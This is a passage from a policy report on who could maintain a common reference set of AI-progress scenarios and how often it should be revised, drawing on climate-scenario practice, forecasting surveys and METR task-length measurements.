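FRI relies on people's forecasts, while the other two use equations. Its scenarios are the closest thing to a reference set in AI forecasting, because several surveys have used them. LEAP asked about slow, moderate and rapid progress in its first report in 2025, and Karger and colleagues used the same three labels in 2026. A later LEAP wave asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). FRI was involved in all three, so the scenarios have not spread far beyond it.

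The wording may also vary. In the LEAP summary, rapid progress means that AI does years of research in days and weeks, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. In the Karger study, years of research take months or even days. The difference may come only from the summaries, but a version number would let readers check.

The Karger team also found that experts differ mainly over economics, with only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts coming from different views of how capable AI would become, according to the team's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This figure may understate disagreement about AI itself. Two economists who imagine different machines when they read "rapid" will give different growth figures, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. More precise scenarios would reduce the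 problem.

### What numbers add and what they cost

Numbers let readers compare studies that seem unrelated. The economists' figure of 3.3% annual growth in the rapid scenario is close to the roughly 3.4% a year between 2024 and 2030 in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, even though AI in their scenario is much weaker and involved in only 12% of work. This puzzle would be hard to see if the scenarios were described only with words such as "rapid" and "substantial".

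Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Anybody will be able to check GATE's 23% soon after 2027 ends, just as METR's estimate showed that the OECD's four-hour limit was wrong. Almost no evidence could disprove a scenario in which growth is simply "unprecedented" or progress "levels off".

The drawback of including numbers is that people repeat them without their conditions. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opens by warning that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years, but later gives the extreme scenario's figure as 17.9%. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* has one in five jobs gone by 2030, though the article then explains that the paper does not mean one in five jobs across the economy. Anthropic's own web page gives the survey result as GDP being 10% higher, while the paper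 gives 8.6%. These slips are small, but a reference set would supply figures to hundreds of studies, and most readers would see those figures second-hand.

The other drawback is that the set would depend on one model. If its official figures came from Korinek and colleagues' model, it could not include FRI's rapid scenario, because the model has no robots to do physical work. The figures would also hide some differences that matter greatly to a study of dangerous capabilities. The model always multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it, so an AI that could do 30% of tasks and that people used 40% of the time would give nearly the same GDP as one that could do 60% and that people used 20% of the time.

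The set would keep most of the benefit of numbers, with fewer drawbacks, if it gave them only for inputs such as capability and adoption and left GDP and unemployment to the studies that use it. Economists could then put the same assumptions about AI into different models and see how much the results depend on the model. But a researcher who studies crime or schools and needs an unemployment rate would have to choose a model or borrow someone else's result. The SSPs avoid this problem by supplying GDP, but GDP is much of what economists want to learn from an AI scenario.

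### Stories with indicators

A set could also describe its scenarios mostly in words and attach a few dated indicators to each. An indicator is a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "by the end of 2028, a robot will have passed this test". Forecasters give each indicator a probability, and anyone can score the forecasts when the date comes. Under one common rule, a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance gets a penalty of 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not.

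The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to write forecasting questions about the main milestones in each of its two pathways to 2035. According to the *AI Pathways* site, a contest with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments ended in November 2025, and the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030. Korinek contributed to one of the two scenarios.

An earlier project by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, began with four scenarios set in 2030 and held a workshop with about 20 participants. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* reports that only five or six people answered each question on average, and that the organisers warned the forecasts had low to moderate resilience. A shared set would probably also have trouble with participation, since it would need enough forecasters for every indicator in every scenario.

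Indicators suit stories because they do not require an economic model, but they can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. GDP and unemployment would be poor early indicators, because Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. The share of work that people do with AI separates the scenarios sooner. The paper estimates that this share was about 1.4% in mid-2026, and its curves reach 2.2%, 3.9% and 7.5% in January 2028 for the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. The mid-2026 figure is rough, however. If the true share was 2.8%, an accurate survey at that time would already have found more AI use than the modest scenario has in January 2028.

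### An illustrative entry

The following entry is invented except for the 18% in the second indicator, which is the estimate that Korinek and colleagues use. The scenario covers a future that the UK set leaves out, in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIS-04, "Capable but little used" |
| Version | 1.0, frozen on 1 March 2027 |
| Narrative | By 2030, AI can do most office work as well as an experienced person, including software projects that take a month. Most organisations hold back. Insurers want a named person to answer for each decision, customers complain when they reach a machine, and old computer systems are hard to connect. Freelancers and small firms use AI heavily. |
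| Assumptions | By January 2030, AI can affect 50% of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive, and people use it for 24% of that work. Robots work mainly in factories and warehouses. Laws stay as they were on the release date. GDP, wages, employment and ownership of the leading AI systems are left to the user. |
| Indicator 1: capability | By 31 December 2028, an AI system on general sale completes at least half of a fixed set of software tasks that each take an experienced person 160 working hours. |
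| Indicator 2: use | In December 2028, no more than 30% of US firms report using AI in the Census Bureau's business survey (18% in late 2025). |
| Indicator 3: robots | By 31 December 2028, no company has sold 100,000 general-purpose household robots in the United States. |
| Test for failure | The scenario has failed if indicator 1 is false on its date, or if more than 40% of firms report using AI in December 2028. A figure between 30% and 40% is a warning. If only indicator 3 is false, the assumption about robots has failed and the rest stands. |

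The test is whether events have contradicted the scenario, regardless of how likely it is. A scenario with a 5% chance can be worth studying for years, but one that assumes firms avoid AI is of little use as a picture of 2030 once half of them have adopted it.

An economist could put this entry straight into the Korinek model. Multiplying 50% by 24% gives 12%, the same share of work as in the substantial scenario. With that scenario's other settings, GDP would be about 8% higher than without AI. A security researcher using the same entry would ignore that figure and study what the few heavy users could do with such capable systems.

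The second indicator is the weakest. It counts a firm that writes one newsletter with AI the same as a firm that automates its whole billing department, and a shop with three employees the same as a bank. Weighted by employees, the share of firms using AI in late 2025 was already 32%. The maintainer would have to choose between the weighted and unweighted figures before the release, since switching afterwards could make a failed scenario appear to have succeeded.

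Forecasters would also need to give a probability for the whole combination. If they put the three indicators at 60%, 50% and 80%, the chance that all three come true could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how the indicators are related. It would be 24% if they were independent, but it is probably lower, because very capable AI makes wide use more likely and so the first two indicators are less likely to come true together.

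## Who would maintain the set

No organisation maintains a shared set of AI scenarios for researchers worldwide, and none of the likely candidates appears to have offered to. The nearest thing to an offer came in July 2026, when the UN's new scientific panel on AI wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks" set by member states. A common set would need a maintainer to last, because somebody has to make even small choices, such as how to count the firms that use AI, and keep to them.

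### The work involved

A maintainer has five jobs:

- Choose the scenarios. With room for only four or five, the maintainer has to decide whether a stall in progress or a loss of control deserves a place.
- Hear objections, preferably before release, from people who think a scenario is impossible or a future is missing.
- Publish numbered versions and keep the old ones available, so that a reader in 2031 can look up the figures behind a 2027 paper.
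- Answer for errors. When METR's estimate overtook the OECD's "Progress Stalls", nobody had clearly taken on the job of warning people who were using it.
- Stay funded. Donors are usually keener to pay for a launch than for corrections five years later.

The table judges seven candidates on the qualities that these jobs need. The ratings are rough and apply only to maintaining scenarios.

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Acceptance by governments | Reach beyond rich countries |
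|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Good | Broad | Good | Good | Strong |
| International AI Safety Report | Good | Strong on risks | Good | Good | Fair |
| OECD | Mixed | Strong | Good | Strong among its members | Weak |
| Research consortium | Good if it has several funders | Strong | Slow in climate research | Takes years to earn | Depends on who joins |
| NeurIPS, an AI conference | Mixed | Strong on AI, weak on economics | Fair | Weak | Fair |
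| Forecasting organisations | Good | Strong on forecasting | Strong | Weak | Unproven |
| AI developers | Weak | Strongest on what AI can do | Strong | Weak | Weak |

### Inclusive, fast and rigorous

No candidate does well in every column, and there is a general argument that none could. In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss international scientific reports on AI risk. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) concluded that no single institution can meet all the demands on such a report.

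A report about only the most advanced AI can be produced quickly, but many governments worry more about missing the benefits of AI and may ignore it. A broader report gives them a reason to take part, but also more to disagree about. Relying on peer-reviewed evidence makes the findings more reliable but leaves out much of the latest information, which companies keep to themselves.

Governments also accept findings more readily when they have helped write them, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the text. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, and the whole assessment process typically takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues think the political risk is greatest where the science is most uncertain, such as in assigning likelihoods to future scenarios.

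One proposal is to produce two separate reports. The UN would run a broad report, drafted with governments over several years. Independent scientists would write an annual report on advanced AI, with a permanent host and funding. The scenarios would go in the scientists' report, because governments could more easily politicise them in the UN report.

The argument only partly applies to a scenario set. Governments would only have to agree that a scenario is worth studying, which is easier than agreeing on a finding. But they would care a great deal about how the scenarios portray them. In the UK's "Take-Off", officials dismiss warnings because of an arms race, and a government that recognised itself there would probably ask for changes. This is a good reason to keep governments out of the drafting, though they could still comment on drafts.

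### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Their three-year terms end in February 2029 (Minkara 2026). Two members come from the United States and two from China. The members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

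The panel can work quickly. It first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and published a report in July. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, with shorter briefs in between.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) contains no scenario set and does not call for one. It briefly lists developments that the panel expects: early AI agents handling real tasks in the short term, networks of agents working together in the medium term, and agents improving themselves in the long term. The panel gives no dates or alternatives, so the list describes a single path.

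The panel relies on other people's estimates of AI's economic effects, and these show why a common set of scenarios would help it. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Another is that it will raise GDP by 5% to 7% over the same period, and a third is that output would rise tenfold under full automation. The panel can report this very wide range, but it can't tell governments how much of it comes from different assumptions about AI.

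The report also contains the kind of mistake a maintainer would have to correct. The main text gives the economists' figure of 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote gives it as total productivity growth.

The panel's main advantage is its reach. It cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Their absence could distort a scenario set, since the same technology can have different effects in different places. The panel notes that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish studies find almost no effect. It also warns that most economic evidence comes from rich countries and may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

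The main obstacle to the panel maintaining the set is its mandate. The General Assembly asked the panel to analyse existing research, and writing scenarios would be new work. It also limited the panel to non-military matters, which would make it awkward to describe an arms race. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund support the panel's secretariat, and the panel would need that money to continue well beyond 2029 to maintain the set.

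The panel also differs from what Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN. They warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might say less about AI risks and still not gain the acceptance that comes from drafting with governments. The panel's members are now independent enough to write scenarios, but governments have less reason to see the results as their own.

### The International AI Safety Report and the OECD

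The International AI Safety Report is close to the independent annual report that Pouget and colleagues recommended. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to BISI's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the report has more than 100 authors and 1,451 references, and more than 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two could easily cooperate but may share blind spots.

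Its writers have worked with the OECD's scenario team, but there is no sign that they want to run a set. Their job is to review evidence, which already takes over a hundred people many months. Assessing studies based on their own scenarios would also be awkward. The IPCC stopped writing scenarios in 2006, and its separation of scenario writing from assessment would be worth copying.

The OECD has come closest to maintaining a shared set, because it published the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, but it has not said that it will keep them up to date. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for a report on advanced AI and called only the OECD strong on competence, citing its long record of yearly expert reports such as the *Economic Outlook*.

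They rated the OECD as mixed on independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusiveness. Its 38 members are mostly wealthy and generally decide by consensus, so one government could hold up a scenario it disliked. China and India have partner status but are not members. An OECD-labelled set would probably be welcome in Paris and London but less so in Beijing, where some of the most capable AI is developed.

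### How a committee made the climate set

The best working example of a maintainer is the ScenarioMIP committee behind the 2026 climate scenarios. ScenarioMIP designs scenarios for the CMIP rounds of climate modelling. Researchers run the committee, and its scenarios don't go to governments for approval.

Van Vuuren and colleagues describe how the work went:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Researchers meet for three days in Reading, England. The committee then sets up task groups that include outside experts. |
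| September 2023 | The committee presents its first ideas in two webinars and asks for comments. |
| Late 2023 | About 80 people around the world, who had volunteered as advisers, receive a draft. |
| May 2024 | Scientists and other users can comment on a new draft in an open review. |
| September 2024 | Modelling teams begin to turn the descriptions into emissions figures. |
| April 2026 | The paper appears, after a further public review at the journal. |

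For each scenario, the project picked one modelling team's version as the marker and discussed the choices with CMIP representatives and potential users. Both reviews of the drafts drew many comments. Outsiders could comment and advise, but there was no vote.

The process took almost three years, which would be far too long for AI. Some of that time went to producing emissions figures for large climate models, a step that an AI set with a few numbers per scenario could skip. The consultation, from the first meeting to the open review, took eleven months.

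### The complaint about a small group

Critics could complain that a process like this lets a small group of researchers shape how governments think about the future. ScenarioMIP lists supporting policy as one of its aims, and its committee made choices with political consequences. For example, its scenarios do not explicitly explore different assumptions about justice, such as which countries should cut emissions most. Van Vuuren and colleagues call that work critically important but leave it to other researchers.

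The groups involved also share members. In April 2023, the IPCC held a workshop in Bangkok on how it uses scenarios. Five of the 18 people on the workshop's steering committee, including van Vuuren, also co-wrote the ScenarioMIP paper. This is unsurprising, since few people have the expertise, but it means that some of the scenarios' designers helped plan the discussion of how to use them.

Workshop participants raised a mild version of the complaint themselves, agreeing that scenario development should become more transparent and inclusive (IPCC, 2023). Governments and other organisations had nominated 387 experts from 88 countries, and 45% of the 94 people who attended came from developing countries or economies in transition. The organisers therefore found plenty of willing experts outside the usual group.

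ScenarioMIP enlarged its committee and created its advisory group partly to answer such concerns. These changes widened the range of people who commented, but consultation alone would not resolve Pielke's objection that nobody independent checks whether the scenarios are plausible before release. An AI committee could answer both complaints by publishing its replies to objections and asking people who had no part in the drafting to review each scenario.

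### A research consortium for AI

The obvious members of an AI consortium are the teams that already write scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of the workshop with the Canadian government, calls its findings preliminary and invites improvements and collaborations. CFG tracks the same features, such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations, across all its scenarios, and a consortium would need to do the same. Neither CIGI nor CFG has proposed a common set.

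Climate modellers have a stronger reason to cooperate than AI researchers do, because their models take so much computing time that they can run only a few scenarios. An economist or security researcher can write a new AI scenario in an afternoon, and may get more credit for it than for using someone else's. To get its set used, a consortium would probably need a funder or a journal that asked every study to include at least one shared scenario.

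The set would also need a host, possibly the International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies around the world. Pouget and colleagues rated the council strong on independence and inclusiveness, but it often gets its money project by project, which is a poor basis for work with no end date.

### A conference as maintainer

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that NeurIPS could do for AI policy what the IPCC does for climate science. NeurIPS is the largest annual meeting of AI researchers, with over 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani suggests starting with low-cost trials, including a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and conference debates with surveys before and after. He says researchers might agree, for example, on which tests of AI to trust and where to set legal thresholds. He does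 not mention a scenario set, and the proposal is his own, not the conference's.

He argues that researchers who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on shared tools, such as better measurement. His argument also applies to a scenario set, because researchers who expect different futures can agree on which ones to study.

He also acknowledges a weakness of consensus that would matter more for scenarios than for tests. Critics of the IPCC say that its search for agreement favours expected, quantified outcomes and plays down extreme possibilities. A conference that voted on scenarios might end up with three versions of moderate progress. The maintainer would need a rule to protect unpopular scenarios, such as reserving a place for one that most members think unlikely.

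NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and industry researchers make up many of its attendees and some of its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Those rules stop a reviewer from judging a colleague's paper, but they would do little if half the participants worked for companies that the scenarios describe. NeurIPS is also short of economists and political scientists, and, as Bommasani expects, many members would say that policy is not its job.

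### Forecasting organisations

The Forecasting Research Institute already reuses its scenarios in its own surveys. Forecasters are used to publishing numbers that others will check, and they can finish work in weeks. Metaculus has experience writing questions with exact rules for deciding the answer, and a scenario's indicators would need such rules.

Neither has suggested that other researchers adopt its scenarios as a standard. Governments have no particular reason to accept a set from a private forecasting group, and surveys of American economic growth would not be much help to a labour ministry in Kenya. An organisation that writes scenarios and then forecasts them also has a mild conflict of interest, because it might avoid futures that are hard to turn into questions, which is another reason for forecasters to supply only the probabilities.

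### When a developer writes the scenarios

AI developers know things that other candidates don't, because they see new systems months before the public and can measure how customers use them. Anthropic has published the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, though it has not offered them as a standard.

An AI developer that maintained the set would have a conflict of interest. It earns more if customers and investors expect its products to do a great deal, and its costs rise if governments restrict those products. It would therefore gain from scenarios in which AI is powerful and its harms are manageable, or in which transfer payments work better than limits on development.

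These incentives conflict, which makes any bias hard to correct. A scenario with very high unemployment may excite investors and alarm legislators. A reader who suspects exaggeration can't just halve the figures, because the developer may have exaggerated growth and understated unemployment.

A conflict of interest does not prove bias, and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues does not present the industry favorably. Dependence on Anthropic's data is a more definite problem, because outsiders would struggle to check a starting figure that comes from the use of the company's own product. The UN panel describes the same imbalance in safety testing, where companies design most of the tests and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

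Readers can deal with a conflict of interest in a single paper because they know who published it and can compare it with other papers. If an AI developer maintained the reference set, that comparison wouldn't help, because the other papers would start from the same scenarios.

Developers could still contribute what they know without choosing the scenarios. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, combine it, remove confidential details and pass it on. The set's maintainer could take its starting figures for AI capability and use from such an intermediary, ideally one that covers several companies.

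### One official maintainer or several

With one maintainer, researchers would know which version to cite and where to send corrections, but they would depend on that body's judgment, its funders and, in the UN's case, the attitudes of its member states. Bommasani notes that parallel efforts usually help research but can make consensus harder to reach, because each group settles on its own version.

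Alternatively, several bodies could publish sets in a common format, as climate researchers do when they submit scenarios to a database. A security institute could then concentrate on loss of control and the OECD on jobs, and the others could continue if one lost its funding. However, fewer studies would share a scenario.

Suppose four maintainers each publish four scenarios, and every study uses three. If researchers picked at random from the 16, two studies would have a 49% chance of sharing at least one scenario. With a single set of four, any two studies would share at least two. A common format makes it easier to see how scenarios differ, but it does not make studies of different scenarios comparable.

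The four maintainers could recover most of the benefit by agreeing on one or two scenarios that all of them publish in identical words. Somebody would still have to maintain those, but that would be much less work than maintaining a full set. Agreeing on two scenarios would also be easier than agreeing on five.

The climate arrangement suggests a way to divide the work on this small core. A committee drawn from the existing scenario teams would write it, with members from outside the rich countries and no votes for developers. The OECD or the International Science Council could host it and publish the versions. The UN panel could then assess studies that use the scenarios, which fits its present mandate, and pass on objections from governments that have no scenario team. This division would use each body's strengths but leave no single body clearly responsible when a scenario turns out to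 be wrong, so the committee would have to accept that responsibility in writing before the first release.

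## How often the set would be revised

Climate researchers spent longer on each new generation of scenarios, from two years on the first to six on the SSPs. An AI set started now that took as long as the SSPs would come out in 2032, after the period that most current AI scenarios cover.

### The climate timetable

*Scenarios* gives the development periods in the first five rows of this table.

| Set | Period of work | Length |
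|---|---|---|
| First IPCC set | 1988–1990 | 2 years |
| Second IPCC set | 1991–1994 | 3 years |
| Third IPCC set | 1996–2000 | 4 years |
| RCPs | 2005–2010 | 5 years |
| SSPs | 2010–2016 | 6 years |
| ScenarioMIP's new scenarios | June 2023 to April 2026 | 34 months |
| Review of the SSPs | 2026–2030 | 4 years planned |

The work grew because the scenarios gained more users. A small expert group wrote the first set as input for climate models. The third set had 50 authors and an open call for contributions. The SSPs also had to suit economists, policy analysts and people who study climate damage. Revisions to a set of AI scenarios meant for every field would probably slow down for the same reason.

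Climate researchers can take six years over a set because their scenarios run to 2100. Six years is about 7% of the period the SSPs cover, but longer than the whole period the OECD's AI set covers. Users also didn't have to wait for the full set, since parts of the SSP framework were in the literature by 2014, according to IIASA.

In February 2026, researchers began a review of the SSPs that could lead to anything from a minor update to a complete redesign. The organisers say on the SEP Working Group's web page, *Scenario Evolution Process*, that volunteers are running the review and that it urgently needs money for staff, workshops and travel. *Community Scenarios beyond the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (van Ruijven, Ebi and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey, a special journal issue, workshops until mid-2027, and an expert meeting in 2027 to propose next steps. The first proposal will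 come about a year or more after the review began.

Some of the review's questions would also come up for AI. The organisers ask whether a scenario should be able to switch paths after a crisis, and whether to include shocks such as pandemics and wars. They also report that scenarios without climate policy look increasingly unrealistic. An AI set that left out government action would face the same objection much sooner, because users could compare it with new laws within a year or two.

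### Teams that work faster

The Centre for Future Generations took eleven months to produce its five AI scenarios. It began in August 2024, showed experts a first draft in September, held feedback sessions in November, finalised the content in April 2025 and published the scenarios in July.

While the team was drafting the scenarios, Donald Trump won re-election and the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open models. The team responded by giving its fastest scenario an additional ending, in which AI development is spread across more countries, but changes made this late got no structured review from outside experts. The team warns that "even a one- to two-month period" can substantially change where AI seems to be heading. The scenarios were published three months after their content was finalized, so by that standard they may already have been out of date.

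The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts more often. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published a *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026, and the title suggests a quarterly series. A few people can update a forecast quickly because they only need to change dates and probabilities, without rewriting a story or consulting its users.

Central banks have the longest record of regular releases. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for testing how banks and economies would cope with climate change and climate policy.

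| Release | Date |
|---|---|
| Phase I | June 2020 |
| Phase II | June 2021 |
| Phase III | September 2022 |
| Phase V | November 2024 |
| Phase VI | Due at the end of 2026 |

The NGFS published the first five releases of its climate scenarios about 13 months apart on average. In its documentation for the third, the NGFS (2022) said that the new release superseded the earlier two.

The NGFS builds each release of its scenarios on existing work. It uses three integrated assessment models, a macroeconomic model and tools for projecting climate impacts (NGFS, 2025). For Phase V, it used the newest SSP figures and added the climate commitments that countries had announced by March 2024 (NGFS, 2024). It released Phase V eight months after that cutoff.

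A new kind of scenario takes longer to produce. ESG News' *NGFS Unveils First-Ever Climate Risk Tool for Short-Term Economic Stress Testing* reports that the NGFS published a conceptual note on short-term scenarios in October 2023. The NGFS had released the first of these scenarios by November 2025. Phase VI is also taking longer than earlier updates. *NGFS VI (BdF)*, a page from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute working on Phase VI, describes a one-year project to improve the existing scenarios and prepare larger changes for later releases. In mid-October 2026, the recent items in the NGFS publications list did not yet include Phase VI.

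A first set of AI scenarios might therefore take a year or two, with later updates taking well under a year.

### How much AI changes while a team is writing

The length of software task that AI can complete about half the time has been growing exponentially. If it doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

The value of d is uncertain. Hobbs and colleagues used seven months for the OECD scenarios. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about six and a half months for the period since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put d at four to four and a half months.

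| Time that passes | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (CFG, from closing the content to publication) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 months (NGFS Phase V, from cutoff to release) | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months (a yearly cycle) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 34 months (ScenarioMIP) | 29 times | 362 times |
| 72 months (SSPs) | 1,248 times | 262,144 times |

The formula stops being useful at the bottom row. In February 2026, leading systems could complete 12-hour tasks. Multiplying 12 hours by 262,144 gives more than three million hours, or about 1,570 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could set such a task or check the work. The formula's output also depends almost entirely on d, since changing d from seven months to four makes the output 210 times larger.

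The UN panel plans a yearly cycle for its reports, which RAND's researchers think may be too slow. If task length doubles every four months (d = 4), it grows eightfold between yearly releases. Three months is about the shortest gap a team could manage if it also wanted outside comments.

However, a scenario remains usable as long as events could still follow the path it describes, even if AI has improved since it was written. The OECD set shows how long this might last. In mid-2030, AI can complete 48-hour software tasks in its "Slows" scenario and 576-hour tasks in "Continues". If task length doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, AI would pass the "Slows" level in October 2026 and the "Continues" level around the end of 2027. If it doubled every seven months, the dates would be April 2027 and May 2029.

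If the faster trend holds, the software figures in three of the four OECD scenarios would be wrong within two years of publication. The figures for other abilities, such as handling objects, could stay accurate much longer.

### When the measurements run out

Nobody can currently say whether AI has passed the 48-hour limit. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a figure of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they were not robust.

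If an AI system completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the result gives a lower limit on its ability but no reliable upper limit. Longer tasks would help, but people have to write them, and experts have to spend days or weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

Other tests can also stop being informative as AI improves. CFG used METR's RE-Bench, which compares AI with human experts on seven research tasks, to measure how far AI can automate AI research. A score of 1 means that the AI matched a strong reference solution. The best system in the original test scored 0.75. CFG expected scores to stop being informative somewhere below 1.7, and its fast scenarios approach 1.7.

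The invented scenario "Capable but little used" would have this problem too. Its first indicator is whether AI can complete half of a set of 160-hour software tasks by the end of 2028. Those tasks are ten times as long as METR can now measure reliably, and the maintainer would need to have them written and timed before the release.

### The harm that frequent changes do

Each revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and comparison is the reason for having a common set. Central banks have already met the difficulty. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists the releases that regulators used in their tests:

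| Release | Regulators |
|---|---|
| Phase II | Bank of England, European Central Bank, Bank of Canada |
| Phase III | Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| Phase IV | Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Bank of Japan |

Six regulators therefore used three versions of the same set. A reader who found that banks in one country were more exposed than those in another would first have to work out how much the scenarios had changed between versions.

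Sometimes the change is large. For Phase V, the NGFS adopted a new damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost economic output, and reported that estimated losses rose significantly as a result (NGFS 2024). Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* puts the new losses at 15% of world GDP by 2050 with 2°C of warming, three times the earlier estimates. A central bank that repeated an old test with Phase V would have found much larger losses from warming even if its banks' loans had not changed.

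The new formula came from a *Nature* paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, published in the same year as Phase V. In August 2025, critics pointed out that the results were sensitive to removing Uzbekistan, whose economic data were inaccurate, and that the paper might understate its uncertainty. The NGFS put a notice to users (NGFS, 2024) on the Phase V download page. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In a statement the same day, the NGFS (2025) identified the affected outputs and promised a new method in the next release, due at the end of 2026.

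The yearly schedule was partly responsible. The criticism arrived within about nine months of the release, and on a slower schedule the NGFS might have waited for it. But waiting would have meant keeping the older, lower estimates, and the NGFS warns that the effects of climate change could be more severe than its scenarios suggest. The NGFS could have reduced the risk by updating the routine data on schedule and releasing the new formula as an optional variant until other researchers had tested it.

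Frequent revision would be especially risky for AI scenarios, because much of the evidence comes from unreviewed company reports and preprints. A maintainer that revised the set every three months would often include findings before anyone had tried to replicate them.

### Frozen versions with an overlap

The simplest protection is to freeze each version and never remove it. The NGFS left the Phase V data up with a warning attached. This is better than deleting the data or quietly changing the figures, because researchers can repeat old calculations and new users know about the fault.

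To make studies that used different versions comparable, the maintainer needs to freeze each version and also provide an overlap period in which teams run both. In a hypothetical example, a 2027 study uses version 1.0 and finds that AI reduces a country's tax revenue by 6%. In 2028, another team uses version 2.0 with a different model and gets 9%. If the second team also runs version 1.0 and gets 8%, then one point of the difference comes from the new version and two from the choice of model. Without the extra run, nobody could separate the two causes.

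Running both the old and new versions of the set takes little extra effort when a computer does the work. Doing so is harder in surveys because respondents tire. A survey team could instead randomly assign half its respondents to each version, but the smaller groups would make the results less precise.

An overlap of about a year would probably be enough for most studies already under way. The overlap also limits how often the maintainer can publish. If a new version appeared every three months and each overlapped with its successor for a year, four or five would be in use at once, and teams would again have to choose among several sets.

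Results can also become harder to compare when users adapt scenarios to their own needs. NGFS's *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) encourages users to adjust assumptions for their region or industry, and offers help in keeping the results comparable. The maintainer of an AI scenario set could more simply ask every study to report one run of the unchanged scenario alongside its adapted ones.

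### Stable stories and newer numbers

A scenario's narrative usually goes out of date more slowly than its figures. The SSPs have kept the same five stories while researchers updated their population and GDP projections. Phase V of the NGFS scenarios already used version 3.0 of the SSPs.

AI scenarios could work the same way. If the length of task AI can complete doubled twice more, a story about a world where AI is capable but organisations hold back from using it would still make sense, and only the capability figure would need to change. CFG's numbers are partly built this way. Its projections of computing power start from an outside estimate of the amount used to train xAI's Grok 3, then grow at a rate chosen for each scenario, initially between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year. A later version could replace the starting figure and keep the stories.

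Some figures also go out of date faster than others. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the share of work that people do with AI rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 3.9% in January 2028. That share doubles about once a year, while task length doubles about every four months. A maintainer could check capability figures every six months and the others once a year.

Version numbers could show users how much the set had changed. Moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 would mean new figures for the same stories, and moving to 2.0 would mean that a story had changed or a scenario had been added or dropped. The distinction would sometimes mislead. If robots suddenly became as capable as software, a maintainer could record this as a new figure, even though it would alter the story of every care home and factory in the set. Any change likely to reverse a study's conclusion should therefore count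 as a change of story.

### Revision triggers

A revision trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that obliges the maintainer to review the set. Triggers let the maintainer respond quickly when much is changing without revising the set in quiet periods. They also make evidence against a scenario harder to ignore, which matters because people who have spent a year on a scenario may be slow to admit that it has failed.

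These are examples of triggers that an AI set could use:

| Event | What the maintainer would do |
|---|---|
| AI clearly passes a scenario's limit for its final year | Warn users at once, then revise or replace the scenario |
| A test can no longer measure the best systems | Choose another indicator and keep the scenario |
| A journal retracts a source of the figures | Mark the affected figures and correct them in the next minor version |
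| A major government adopts a law that the scenarios leave out | Decide whether to change the assumption about laws |

The first of these would have revealed the problem with the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario in the month of its release, when METR's estimate was already more than two and a half times the scenario's limit.

The margin matters because measurements can be revised. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% fall equals about 39 days of progress. A trigger that went off at the first reading above a limit could force a review because of an error that is corrected a month later. It would be safer to require a reading of twice the limit, or two independent measurements above it.

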